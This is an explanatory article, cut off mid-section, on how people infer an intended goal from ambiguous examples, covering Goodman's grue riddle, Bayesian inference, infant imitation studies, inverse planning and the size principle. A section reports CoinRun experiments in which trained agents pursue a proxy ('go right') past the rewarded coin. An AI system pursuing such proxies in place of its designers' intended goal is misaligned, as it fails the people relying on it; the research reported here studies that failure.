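# How people infer an intended goal from examples that fit more than one

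## Why can examples alone not settle which goal was meant?

People often work out what someone wants by watching what that person does, or from a few examples given on purpose. A child sees where a parent puts the toys at the end of the day, and a new employee sees which letters the manager answers first. Such examples nearly always fit more than one goal, yet people usually settle on one. Philosophers have long asked what could justify that choice, and psychologists study how people make it.

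A small case shows the difficulty. A woman picks up a toy and puts it in a box. The box is red, and it stands on the left. She does the same the next day, and the day after that. Her *intended goal*, meaning whatever the person who gives or performs the examples is trying to achieve or convey, could be to get the toy into a red box, wherever the box stands. It could be to get the toy into the box on the left, whatever its colour. Or she might care about both. That makes three candidate rules, "red", "left" and "red and left", and three kinds of demonstration that bear on them:

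| Where the toy goes | "red" | "left" | "red and left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red box on the left | fits | fits | fits |
| red box on the right | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| blue box on the left | ruled out | fits | ruled out |

If a woman demonstrates a goal by using a red box on the left, the rule could be "red", "left", or "red and left", and repeating the demonstration rules out none of them. Using a red box on the right would leave only "red", and using a blue box on the left would leave only "left". No number of demonstrations can leave only "red and left", because any demonstration it allows also fits the two broader rules. A learner who ends up believing it has relied on something besides eliminating rules that don't fit the demonstrations. Perhaps the woman shook her head at the other boxes, or perhaps the learner found it odd that she never used them.

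Colour and place are *confounded cues* here, features that always occur together in the examples, so the examples cannot show which one matters. If the woman cares about colour, then place is a *proxy*, a feature that coincides with the intended goal in the examples but may not elsewhere. A learner who goes by place makes no mistakes until somebody moves the boxes.

Moving the boxes can also show what the learner inferred. An experimenter can put the red box on the right and a blue one on the left, hand the learner the toy, and watch where the learner puts it. This is a *cue-conflict test*, a test item that separates features which went together in the examples. It shows which cue the learner used, but not which one the woman meant. It can't identify a learner who inferred "red and left", because neither box fits and the learner has to pick one anyway. Asking about each box separately would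 reveal this.

### Green, grue and the number of rules that fit

A richer set of examples can decide among these three rules, but not among all possible rules. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983). Goodman imagines that every emerald examined before some time *t* is green. He defines a thing as "grue" if it was examined before *t* and is green, or if it was not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is then both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* adds that anyone can make up infinitely many such words, each with its own prediction.

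Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as a trick word just because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to mention a date to define "green", so the form of the two languages doesn't show which one to use. Goodman's own solution appealed to habit. People have projected "green" onto new cases many times and "grue" hardly ever, so "green" is better entrenched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this describes how people choose their predicates but gives no ultimate justification for the choice.

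The same point can be made without odd words, by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible cases, each of which can receive one of *k* labels, and a learner has seen *m* of them. Then $k^{n-m}$ rules fit everything seen so far, and for any unseen case those rules divide equally among the *k* possible answers. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With the toy there are four kinds of box (red or blue, left or right), and a rule accepts or rejects each kind, which makes 16 rules. A red-left demonstration leaves 8, including the three rules in the table, "any box at all" and the peculiar "red boxes on the left, blue boxes on the right". Of the 8, 4 accept the red box on the right and 4 reject it. A learner who gave all 8 equal weight would know no more about that box than before the demonstration.

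Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is that it leaves every number unchanged, so it maps 0 to 0. The function $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations equally well but maps 0 to 9. These are two of about 288 quintillion functions that fit.

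In practice, experience with earlier problems surely shows people which rules to expect, and they must have learned a good deal of what they bring to the toy case somewhere. But experience can't be the complete answer, because going from earlier problems to the next one is itself generalizing from finitely many examples, so the same count applies. A learner has to start with some preference that did not come from the data. We can't tell from this argument which preference that is, or whether two learners will share it. The argument also treats every conceivable rule as possible, which no actual person does.

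When examples fit more than one generalization, a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them. Machine learning researchers call this an *inductive bias*, using "bias" as a neutral term. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) takes its definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who counted as bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. His list of useful biases goes beyond simplicity, the one usually discussed, to include factual knowledge of the domain, analogy with earlier generalizations, how the learner will use the result, and knowledge of where the examples came from. Each of these has a counterpart in the toy case. For example, a learner may know that this woman sorts things by colour, or that someone else set out the boxes and left her no choice.

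### Bayes' rule

A formula from probability theory helps to sort these influences. Write *h* for a hypothesis about the goal and *d* for the examples. Bayes' rule states that

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(h) \times P(d \mid h)$$

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the examples (the *posterior*) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the *prior*) times the probability of getting those examples if the hypothesis were true (the *likelihood*). In *No Model, No Inference*, the philosopher Elliott Sober applies this to Goodman's riddle and concludes that one hypothesis can end up more probable than another only if it had a higher prior, a higher likelihood or both.

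The likelihoods don't distinguish green from grue. Anyone who sets out to examine emeralds before *t* is certain to find green ones whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, so both likelihoods equal 1. Each green emerald lowers the probability of alternatives such as "emeralds come in many colours", but it raises the probability of both generalizations by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value.

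The same can happen in the toy case. Say a learner starts by giving "red" a probability of 0.45, "left" 0.45 and "red and left" 0.10, and assumes that the toy was certain to land in the red box on the left under any of these rules, perhaps because no other suitable box was within reach. Each demonstration then multiplies all three probabilities by 1, so after a hundred demonstrations they are still 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

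People could break the tie through either the prior or the likelihood. Someone who has noticed that the woman also sorts her socks by colour will start with a prior of more than 0.45 on "red". The likelihood can break the tie if the learner drops the assumption that the toy was bound to land where it did. A person who cared only about colour would presumably have sometimes used a red box on the right if one had been available, so a long run of red-left placements would then count against "red". How strongly it counts depends on how the learner assumes the examples came about.

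Sober was uneasy about priors. He thought an objective prior requires a chance process that could have made the hypothesis true, and no such process set the colour of emeralds. A subjective prior only describes the person who holds it, so it gives no one else a reason to agree. He suggested that people favour "green" because they hold theories about the world, for instance that emeralds share a physical structure and that structure fixes colour. His objection concerns what people ought to believe. It has much less force against a psychologist who uses Bayes' rule to describe what people do believe, because their subjective priors are what the psychologist is trying to find out.

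### A coin at the end of the level

A well-known machine learning experiment has the same ambiguity as the red box on the left. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour brings reward. Only the coin brought reward, but in the standard training levels it always lay at the far right, next to a wall. As a result, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward across 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of play.

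The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as well as before, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and give the clearest figures. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that moved or jumped rightward at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way, so the trained agent's score is little evidence that it was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their paper promotes a company's own remedy, so they had an interest in the ordinary agent doing badly. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline,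 the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline implies, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system competently pursues a proxy when the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. Competence is part of the definition because an agent that fell into the first pit would also have failed, but only from lack of skill, without showing any particular goal. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it optimizes some goal than if it follows a fixed table of reactions. The designers rewarded the right thing, the coin, but the training levels fit more than one explanation of what the reward was for.

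Separating the cues during training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. Other tasks can require more variation. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a growing region around that corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

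Armstrong and colleagues' system formed two hypotheses about the reward, and a person could then choose between two pictures, one typical of each hypothesis. This was in effect a cue-conflict test for the person who knew which goal was meant. After that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a cue-conflict test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape. Whether that counts as an error depends on which goal the designers intended, which the training did not settle.

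### Inferring a goal and adopting one

Working out what someone wants is different from adopting it as one's own goal. A child may understand that her mother wants the toys in the red box and still leave them on the floor. Another child may put every toy in the red box out of habit, without thinking about what her mother wants.

The CoinRun agents are more like the child with the habit than the defiant child. Reward shaped their behavior directly, and nothing in their training required them to work out what the designers intended. The result therefore should not be read as a wrong guess about human intentions.

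The agents are also a crude example of how evaluating and acting can diverge. Each consisted of a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and an *actor*, which picks the moves. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor reached it 114 times and each time kept going right, through the wall and away from the spot the critic rated highest, so the two parts had acquired different proxies. Langosco and colleagues note that such a mismatch could spoil an agent's behaviour even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

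With human learners, the distinction between inferring a goal and acting on it affects what an experiment measures. Asking a child "Where does she want it?" measures the inference. If the experimenter instead hands over the toy and watches, the result also depends on what the child feels like doing.

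## How do infants and children work out what an action was for?

Infants cannot say what they think someone is trying to do, so psychologists rely on two indirect measures. One is looking time, because infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. The other is imitation. An experimenter performs an action, hands the child the materials and sees which parts of the action the child copies. Looking time comes closer to measuring only the child's inference about the goal.

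### The object or the place

In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (1998), the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested a case much like the red box on the left. Infants of 6 and 9 months watched a person reach for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The reach was the same every time, so the person could have wanted either the bear or to get to that spot. Once the infants had lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys. The infants then looked longer when the person reached for the ball in the old spot than when she reached for the bear in the new one, so they had apparently expected her to go for the bear. According to *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (Hernik and Southgate, 2012), researchers have since used this kind of test to argue that infants also see goals in pointing, gazing and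 lifting.

Nothing in the demonstrations favoured the bear over the spot, so the infants must have already had that preference. Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things and grasp them, don't seem to have it. In Woodward's test they look equally long at both outcomes. But if they first practise moving toys with Velcro "sticky mittens", they respond as older infants do. This suggested to many researchers that infants learn what other people's reaches are for by reaching themselves. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) proposed instead that 3-month-olds may already take a reach to have some purpose, but not yet know whether people reach for things or for places.

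Woo and colleagues ran five experiments with 3-month-olds, 20 in the first and 24 in each of the others. The infants saw an actor touch an object up to 14 times, and each touch made the objects change colour and a bell ring. The objects then changed places, and the actor reached either for a different object or to a different place.

| What the infants had watched | Mean look, different object | Mean look, different place |
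|---|---|---|
| same object, same place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| same object, two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| same place, two objects | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| same place, two objects (actor sits elsewhere at test) | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| hand falls on the same object, two places | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

When object and place were confounded, the infants had no expectation about which one the actor would stick to. When he pursued one object to two places, they expected him to stick to the object. When he reached to one place for two different objects, they expected him to stick to the place, even if he later had to get there by a new path. From the varied examples, these infants drew the conclusions that the table of red and blue boxes allows.

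The equal looking in the first experiment would mean little alone, because infants who saw no purpose in the reach would also look equally. The next three experiments make that explanation unlikely. The last experiment tests another explanation, that infants just noticed which object kept changing colour when a hand touched it. The actor looked away while the back of his hand dropped onto the object. His hand touched the object as regularly as before, but the infants formed no expectation. Woo and colleagues changed the gaze, the movement and the side of the hand together, so it remains unclear which of these the infants needed. They also ran the first experiment in a laboratory and the others over video calls, which is why the looking times in the first row are so much longer.

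If this account is right, the 9-month-old's preference for the bear is learned and specific to reaching. Woo and colleagues expect different preferences for other actions, because people usually walk to get to a place but dance for the sake of the movements. Experimenters now use varied examples when they want an infant to see a particular goal. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026), for instance, a gloved hand gathers several blocks along different paths and lines them up, so that infants will infer that the goal is to collect blocks.

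### The movement or its result

A child who copies someone also has to decide whether it matters how the action was done. Harold Bekkering, Andreas Wohlschläger and Merideth Gattis studied this with preschool children in *Imitation of gestures in children is goal-directed* (2000). An experimenter sat facing the child and touched one of two dots on the table, sometimes with the hand on that side and sometimes by reaching across with the other. The children touched the correct dot but preferred the hand on the same side as the dot, even after the experimenter had reached across. When the experimenter made the same movements with no dots on the table, the preference disappeared.

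Bekkering and colleagues concluded that the children treated the dot as the goal and the choice of hand as a means to it, and that without a dot, the movement itself became the goal. Limited memory probably also plays a part. When the experimenter touched her ears, the children made the same substitution, but not when she always touched the same ear and they had only the hand to remember. Still, when the children had too much to copy, they got the hand wrong rather than the target.

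Malinda Carpenter, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello found something similar in much younger children, in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (2005). An adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. For some infants the mouse ended up in a little house, while for others it ended at the same spot with no house there. Infants who had seen the house usually put the mouse in it without the hopping. Infants who had seen no house copied the hopping and the noises. The adult moved the mouse the same way in both cases, so what the infants copied must have depended on whether a result could explain the movement.

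Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, studied when adults think a movement is its own goal. They showed 128 people online an animated character, Tim, who repeatedly jumped, slid left and back, jumped, and slid right and back. For 26 people, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour, and all 26 said he intended to sort them. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said Tim just intended to make the movements, and 33 thought he was after something outside himself, such as an object out of reach. Fewer said he was dancing, exercising or entertaining someone.

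Everyone then saw one more move and said whether they had expected it. Of the 43 people who thought the movements were the goal, 36 gave answers that fitted a continuing left-right pattern. Of the 26 who had watched the same empty scene but named an outside goal, only 15 did, which is no better than chance. So people who saw identical examples had different expectations about the next move, depending on the goal they had inferred.

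Two further experiments tested why viewers took the movements themselves to be Tim's goal. In the first, 14 of 30 viewers named the movements as his intention when he moved by himself, but none did when he was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path. In the second, Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it, and none of 30 viewers thought that hopping was the point. When he hopped towards the box and back again, 10 of 30 did, and when he then hopped towards it once more, 12 of 30 did. He finished in the same place in the third version as in the first, so viewers weren't just responding to a failure to get anywhere. They treated the movement itself as the goal when it was deliberate and made no sense as a route to anything else.

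Schachner and Carey explain why people treat a movement as its own goal only as a last resort. Any possible movement could be somebody's goal, so each one has a very low prior probability. People therefore favor an outside goal if it explains the movement reasonably well. This account fits the infants who copied the mouse's hopping only when there was no house, although the experiments with Tim tested only adults.

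### Failed attempts and accidents

An action can also fail to achieve its goal. In *Understanding the intentions of others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do various things, such as pull apart a small dumbbell while his hand kept slipping off the end. The children then pulled it apart themselves, though they had never seen it come apart. They did not do this after watching a mechanical device make the same movements. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, report that other teams replicated the finding at 18 and 15 months, but not at 12 months. They add that the 12-month-olds may have understood the goal but been unable to imagine a result nobody had shown them.

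On a more sceptical reading, a failed pull draws attention to the ends of the dumbbell, and a curious child who tugs there will discover that it comes apart. The comparison with the mechanical device only partly answers this objection, because children might attend to a machine differently or be less inclined to copy it.

Accidents pose the opposite problem because the child sees a result that nobody intended. Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Tomasello tested twenty infants in *Fourteen- through 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (1998). An adult performed two actions on an object, and then something interesting happened. She said "There!" with intentional actions and "Woops!" with accidental ones. The result followed both actions, so her voice was the cue to which were intentional. The infants copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental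 ones. But the tone of "Woops!" might simply make an action less inviting, in which case infants could respond to it without any idea of intention.

One way to test such deflationary readings is to see whether the same infants are selective in tasks that look different. Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, took this approach with 37 infants and two dissimilar imitation tasks, and report that selectivity was stable. This is some evidence that the same ability underlies both tasks, though a general tendency to pay attention to adults might also carry over between tasks.

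### The head touch

In the experiments with the mouse and the dots, children ignored how an action was done when they could see its goal. Taking the person's circumstances into account would be a harder inference. Somebody who climbs over a fence presumably wants what is behind it, but if the gate was open, that doesn't explain why they climbed.

Even very young infants seem to have some expectation that people will act efficiently. Woo and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which 3-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier to touch a ball. When the barrier was gone, the infants expected her to reach straight for the ball, but only if her touch had previously made it light up and make a sound.

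In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether infants use this kind of reasoning when deciding what to copy. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. Her hands lay free on the table for 13 of the infants, while for the other 14 she had pretended to be cold and was holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the hands-free group used their heads on the lamp, compared with only 21% of the hands-occupied group.

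The three researchers explained this as *rational imitation*. An infant with free hands has no reason to copy a woman who uses her head only because her hands are full. But if her hands are free, she must have some reason for using her head, so the action is worth trying. The result became well known, and a long dispute followed.

One rival explanation is that the blanket wrapped around the woman distracts infants, so they may take in less of what she does with her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first replicated the original difference. They then added a condition in which the experimenter wore the blanket throughout the warm-up, so that the infants were used to it by the time she bent over the lamp. Her hands were still occupied, but 11 of 15 infants (73%) copied the head touch. This is hard to reconcile with rational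 imitation, because the infants had had even longer to notice that she couldn't use her hands. The result may not be decisive, though, because she had spent the warm-up kicking a ball, and the infants may have come to see doing things without hands as a game. Beisert and colleagues also tested whether a distraction would reduce copying when the experimenter's hands were free, but this evidence was weaker. With red smiley faces beside her, 8 of 15 infants copied her, which did not differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

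Another explanation is that infants copy an action more readily when it matches something their own bodies can do, as Markus Paulus and colleagues argued in *Imitation in infancy: Rational or motor resonance?* (2011). An infant who bends down to a table has to put both hands on it for support, and only the hands-free adult has her hands on the table. They found that infants often copied the adult when she rested each hand on a ball on the table, but seldom when she held her free hands in the air or let them hang under a buttoned blanket. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that infants may not know what a button does, and that hands under a blanket may look occupied to them. Their reply does not address the hands in the air, a posture that Beisert and colleagues think was simply distracting. Beisert and colleagues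 also note that the motor account can't explain why infants copied the familiar woman in the blanket, whose hands were not on the table.

In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely also gave up the original explanation, which two of them had proposed. They conceded that it was close to unfalsifiable, since both copying and not copying would count as signs of rationality. They then repeated the experiment with 69 infants. The difference between free and occupied hands reappeared when the adult looked at and spoke to the infant, but not when the infant just happened to see the adult use the lamp. Király and colleagues attribute this to natural pedagogy, a readiness to learn from people who address the learner directly. Infants who copied the action had watched the demonstration for about as long as those who didn't (34.4 and 34.1 seconds), which counts somewhat against the attention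 account.

Every infant used a hand on the lamp first. Of the 28 who went on to use their heads, only three began with the forehead, while ten used their mouths. This is hard to explain with any account based on copying movements. If the infants had picked up a goal, it was something like "touch the lamp with your head", with the details left open.

The largest failure to replicate comes from Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*. They tested 63 infants, some in a laboratory and some at home or in day care, and found no difference.

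| Head touches by infants | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| original experiment (2002) | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses infant | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues, both settings | 46% | 46% |

In Heimann and colleagues' version, the experimenter did not shiver or say that she was cold, so the infants may not have understood why she was wrapped in a blanket or that she needed her hands to hold it. However, Heimann and colleagues point to an experiment in which 12-month-olds imitated selectively without such verbal cues. The adult's hands in that experiment were tied to the table, because covering them had not been enough to produce selective imitation.

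An experiment by Schwier and colleagues best avoids both rival explanations, because there was no blanket to distract the infants and the experimenter's posture was the same in both conditions. Instead of a lamp, the experiment used a toy dog, which 32 infants aged 12 months watched go up to a house and jump in through the chimney. The door was open in one condition and locked in the other. When the infants took their turn, the door was open for all of them. Of those who had seen the dog use the chimney when the door was open, 13 of 16 (81%) used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of 16 (44%) when the door had been locked. But the difference appeared only on the second of two trials, and the researchers excluded 15 other infants for fussiness or lack of interest.

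The basic head-touch effect is probably real under the original procedure, since even the critics reproduced it. But it is fragile, and at least some of it seems to come from what infants notice. It is therefore weak evidence that one-year-olds reason about why a person chose one means over another. The evidence that infants expect efficient action doesn't depend on this effect.

### Inverse planning

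All of these accounts lean on an informal idea of a sensible action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, made that idea precise. Someone who plans starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer can run the same reasoning backwards and ask which goal would have made the observed action a sensible one, which is *inverse planning*. Write *g* for the goal, *a* for the action and *s* for the situation, including any walls and blankets. Bayes' rule then gives

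$$P(g \mid a, s) \propto P(g) \times P(a \mid g, s)$$

The first factor is the prior. The second, the likelihood, is how probable the action would be for a person with that goal in that situation, and Baker and colleagues get it from the assumption that people plan approximately rationally. A simple version considers only the actions that would achieve the goal and makes each one less probable the more it costs:

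$$P(a \mid g, s) \propto e^{-\beta \, C(a)}$$

Here *C(a)* is the cost of the action, such as the number of steps in a path, and β is how strictly the observer expects people to be efficient. If β is zero, the observer expects cost to make no difference, and if it is very large, the observer expects people always to choose the action with the lowest cost.

Suppose somebody has moved the boxes. A blue box stands on the left, 2 steps from the woman with the toy, and the red box stands on the right, 6 steps away. She walks past the blue box and puts the toy in the red one. This rules out "left" but fits both "red" and "any box at all", so the observer has to use the length of the walk to judge between those two. If the woman wants the red box, she has to walk 6 steps, so the probability of the long walk is 1. If any box would do, she could walk 2 steps or 6. With β at 0.5, the two walks get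 weights of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, so the probability of the long one is 0.05 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.12. An observer who first thought the two goals equally likely now gives "red" a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.12), or about 0.89. After a second detour of the same kind, it is about 0.99.

If the red box had been the near one, the short walk would have had a probability of 1 under "red" and 0.88 under "any box". The observer would then give "red" a probability of 0.53, barely above the starting point. The woman's goal would be the same in both cases, but the observer could identify it only from the detour.

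The same calculation can explain how infants interpret the head touch. Say an infant gives a probability of 0.8 to "get the light on" and 0.2 to "get the light on with the head". If the adult's hands are occupied, she would use her head under either goal, so the probabilities don't change. If her hands are free, she would rarely use her head just to get the light on, perhaps 5% of the time. The probability of "with the head" then rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.83. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them in infants. But the account can be refuted, because it predicts a difference between the two conditions, and Heimann and colleagues found none.

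With adults, Baker and colleagues could compare the calculation with people's judgments. An early version, *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (2005), fitted adult observers' predictions and qualitatively accounted for several infant findings. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe tested several models on judgments people made during an action and in retrospect. The 2009 paper added three experiments in which people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged their goals. Models of this kind predicted the judgments well, but different tasks called for different assumptions about which goals a figure might have, such as whether its goal could change along the way. The fit, which comes from very simple displays, therefore supports the general form of the reasoning more than any one set of priors.

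It is less clear whether infants do anything like this. Liu and Spelke (2016) cite evidence that 5-year-olds attribute beliefs and desires to people by assuming that those people planned for the best outcome, but leave open where that ability comes from. Liu (2021) notes that infants in their first year are sensitive to goals, obstacles and costs, and asks whether they combine these into a single understanding of other people or handle each separately. An infant who looks longer at a needless detour might only be noticing that people don't usually move that way.

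Inverse planning also cannot separate two goals that would lead a sensible person to act the same way, and no amount of data about infants would change that. When the only box within reach is red and on the left, someone who wants a red box and someone who wants the left one would take the same walk, so the observer has only the prior to go on. Likewise, in Woodward's study, a reach to the left is equally efficient for someone who wants the bear and someone who wants to touch that spot, so the 9-month-olds' expectation can only have come from what they already believed about reaching. Baker and colleagues' formula shows how an observer should use such a belief, but the belief has to be supplied as an input.

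## How do people judge how far a rule reaches from a few cases?

Suppose the woman has now put the toy in the red box on the left three times. The rules "red", "left" and "red and left" all still fit, but the repetition may count against the first two, which are broader, depending on how the examples came about. Psychologists work with two simple assumptions about this.

### Weak and strong sampling

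Under *weak sampling*, the learner assumes that someone picked the examples without regard to the rule and then labelled them. Suppose a child points at boxes at random and asks each time whether the toy could go there. The child points at the red box on the left three times, and the woman says yes each time. She would have given those answers under any of the three rules, and her rule didn't influence where the child pointed, so the learner's probabilities for the rules don't change.

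Under *strong sampling*, the learner assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases the rule covers. Say all four kinds of box (red or blue, left or right) are within reach, and the woman picks at random among those that suit her. If her rule is "red", two boxes suit her, and she will use the red box on the left half the time. If her rule is "left", she will also use that box half the time. If her rule is "red and left", only that box suits her, so she will use it every time.

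Write |*h*| for the number of cases that rule *h* covers. If the draws are independent, the likelihood of *n* examples that all fit the rule is

$$P(d \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

and it is zero if any example falls outside the rule. This gives the *size principle*: a narrower rule that fits the examples gains on a broader one with every further example. After three red-left demonstrations the likelihoods are 1/8 for "red", 1/8 for "left" and 1 for "red and left". With equal priors, the probability of "red and left" is 1 / (1 + 1/8 + 1/8), or 0.8.

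| Red-left demonstrations | "red" | "left" | "red and left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| two | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| three | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The rules "red" and "left" cover equally many boxes, so repeating the example makes both less likely at the same rate and strengthens only the narrower rule, "red and left". If the woman cares only about colour and uses the left-hand box because it is closer, a learner who assumes strong sampling will grow more and more confident of the wrong rule.

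To judge a new box, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the rules that cover it. Only the rule "red" covers the red box on the right, so the learner accepts that box with a probability of 0.25 after one demonstration and 0.10 after three. The probabilities are the same for the blue box on the left. In a cue-conflict test between those two boxes, this learner would have no preference, and it would become more reluctant to use either as demonstrations accumulate.

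The result also depends on which other cases the learner has in mind. If boxes came in five colours, "left" would cover five kinds of box and "red" still only two. Three demonstrations would then favour "red" over "left" by (5/2)³, or about 16 to 1, though "red and left" would still be favoured over both. The learner's priors matter too. With two colours, a learner who starts with a probability of 0.10 for "red and left" and 0.45 for each of the others needs four demonstrations before the joint rule becomes more likely than not.

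### From one example to several

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested the size principle with a number game. Eight people imagined a computer program that accepts some of the numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. They saw either one or four numbers that the program accepted, and rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

Given only the example 16, people were unsure which other numbers fit the rule. They rated most numbers about equally, with slightly higher ratings for 8 than for 9 and for 17 than for 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted nearly all powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, although "even numbers" also fits all four examples. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If each example is picked at random from the numbers that fit the rule, one example favours powers of two over even numbers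 by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 4,800 to 1.

With 16, 23, 19 and 20 as examples, no simple arithmetical rule applied. People accepted numbers close to the examples and became less confident as the distance grew. The size principle also explains this. The range from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the range from 15 to 24 contains ten, so after four examples the narrower range is ahead by only 2.4 to 1. Many ranges of similar size remain plausible, and people's ratings resemble an average over them.

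Tenenbaum's full model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle, which amounts to weak sampling, accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the narrowest available rule accounted for 47%. The experiment was small, and participants learned from the instructions that the examples were random ones the program would accept. It therefore shows that people reason in line with strong sampling when told it applies, but not whether they assume it unprompted.

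The size principle needs strong priors to be useful. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only the four numbers people saw, so the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. Nobody chose it, presumably because it seemed implausible to begin with. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that a learner who gave every conceivable set of objects the same prior would always conclude that the rule covers only the examples.

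Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments were about the meanings of new words. If somebody points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Two more Dalmatians called "fep" rule out none of these. But if the word meant "dog", it would be what Xu and Tenenbaum call a *suspicious coincidence* that all three were Dalmatians.

In the first experiment, 22 adults saw photographs of one or three objects with a new name and picked out the other objects the name applied to. Two later experiments used toys and each tested 36 children aged 3 and 4. The table gives the results for the adults and the second group of children. It uses dogs as the example, but the results are averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

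| Examples of the word | Adults: other breeds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other breeds of dog | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| dogs of three breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both groups applied the word more narrowly after three dogs of one breed than after one dog. The extra examples ruled out no further meanings, so simple elimination cannot explain this. Hearing the word more often cannot explain the children's responses either, because in the experiment shown here, the experimenter named the single object three times and each of the three objects once.

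Adults were much more willing than children to extend a word from one dog to dogs in general. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that speakers usually name things at this middle level, saying "dog" rather than "Dalmatian" or "animal". If so, part of adults' apparent skill at interpreting examples comes from what they already expect about how words are used.

### One at a time, and in which order

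In those experiments, all three examples were visible at once. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, proposed that this caused the narrowing, rather than any reasoning about samples. On their account, someone who sees three Dalmatians side by side compares them, notices the fine details they share, and then looks for those details in other dogs.

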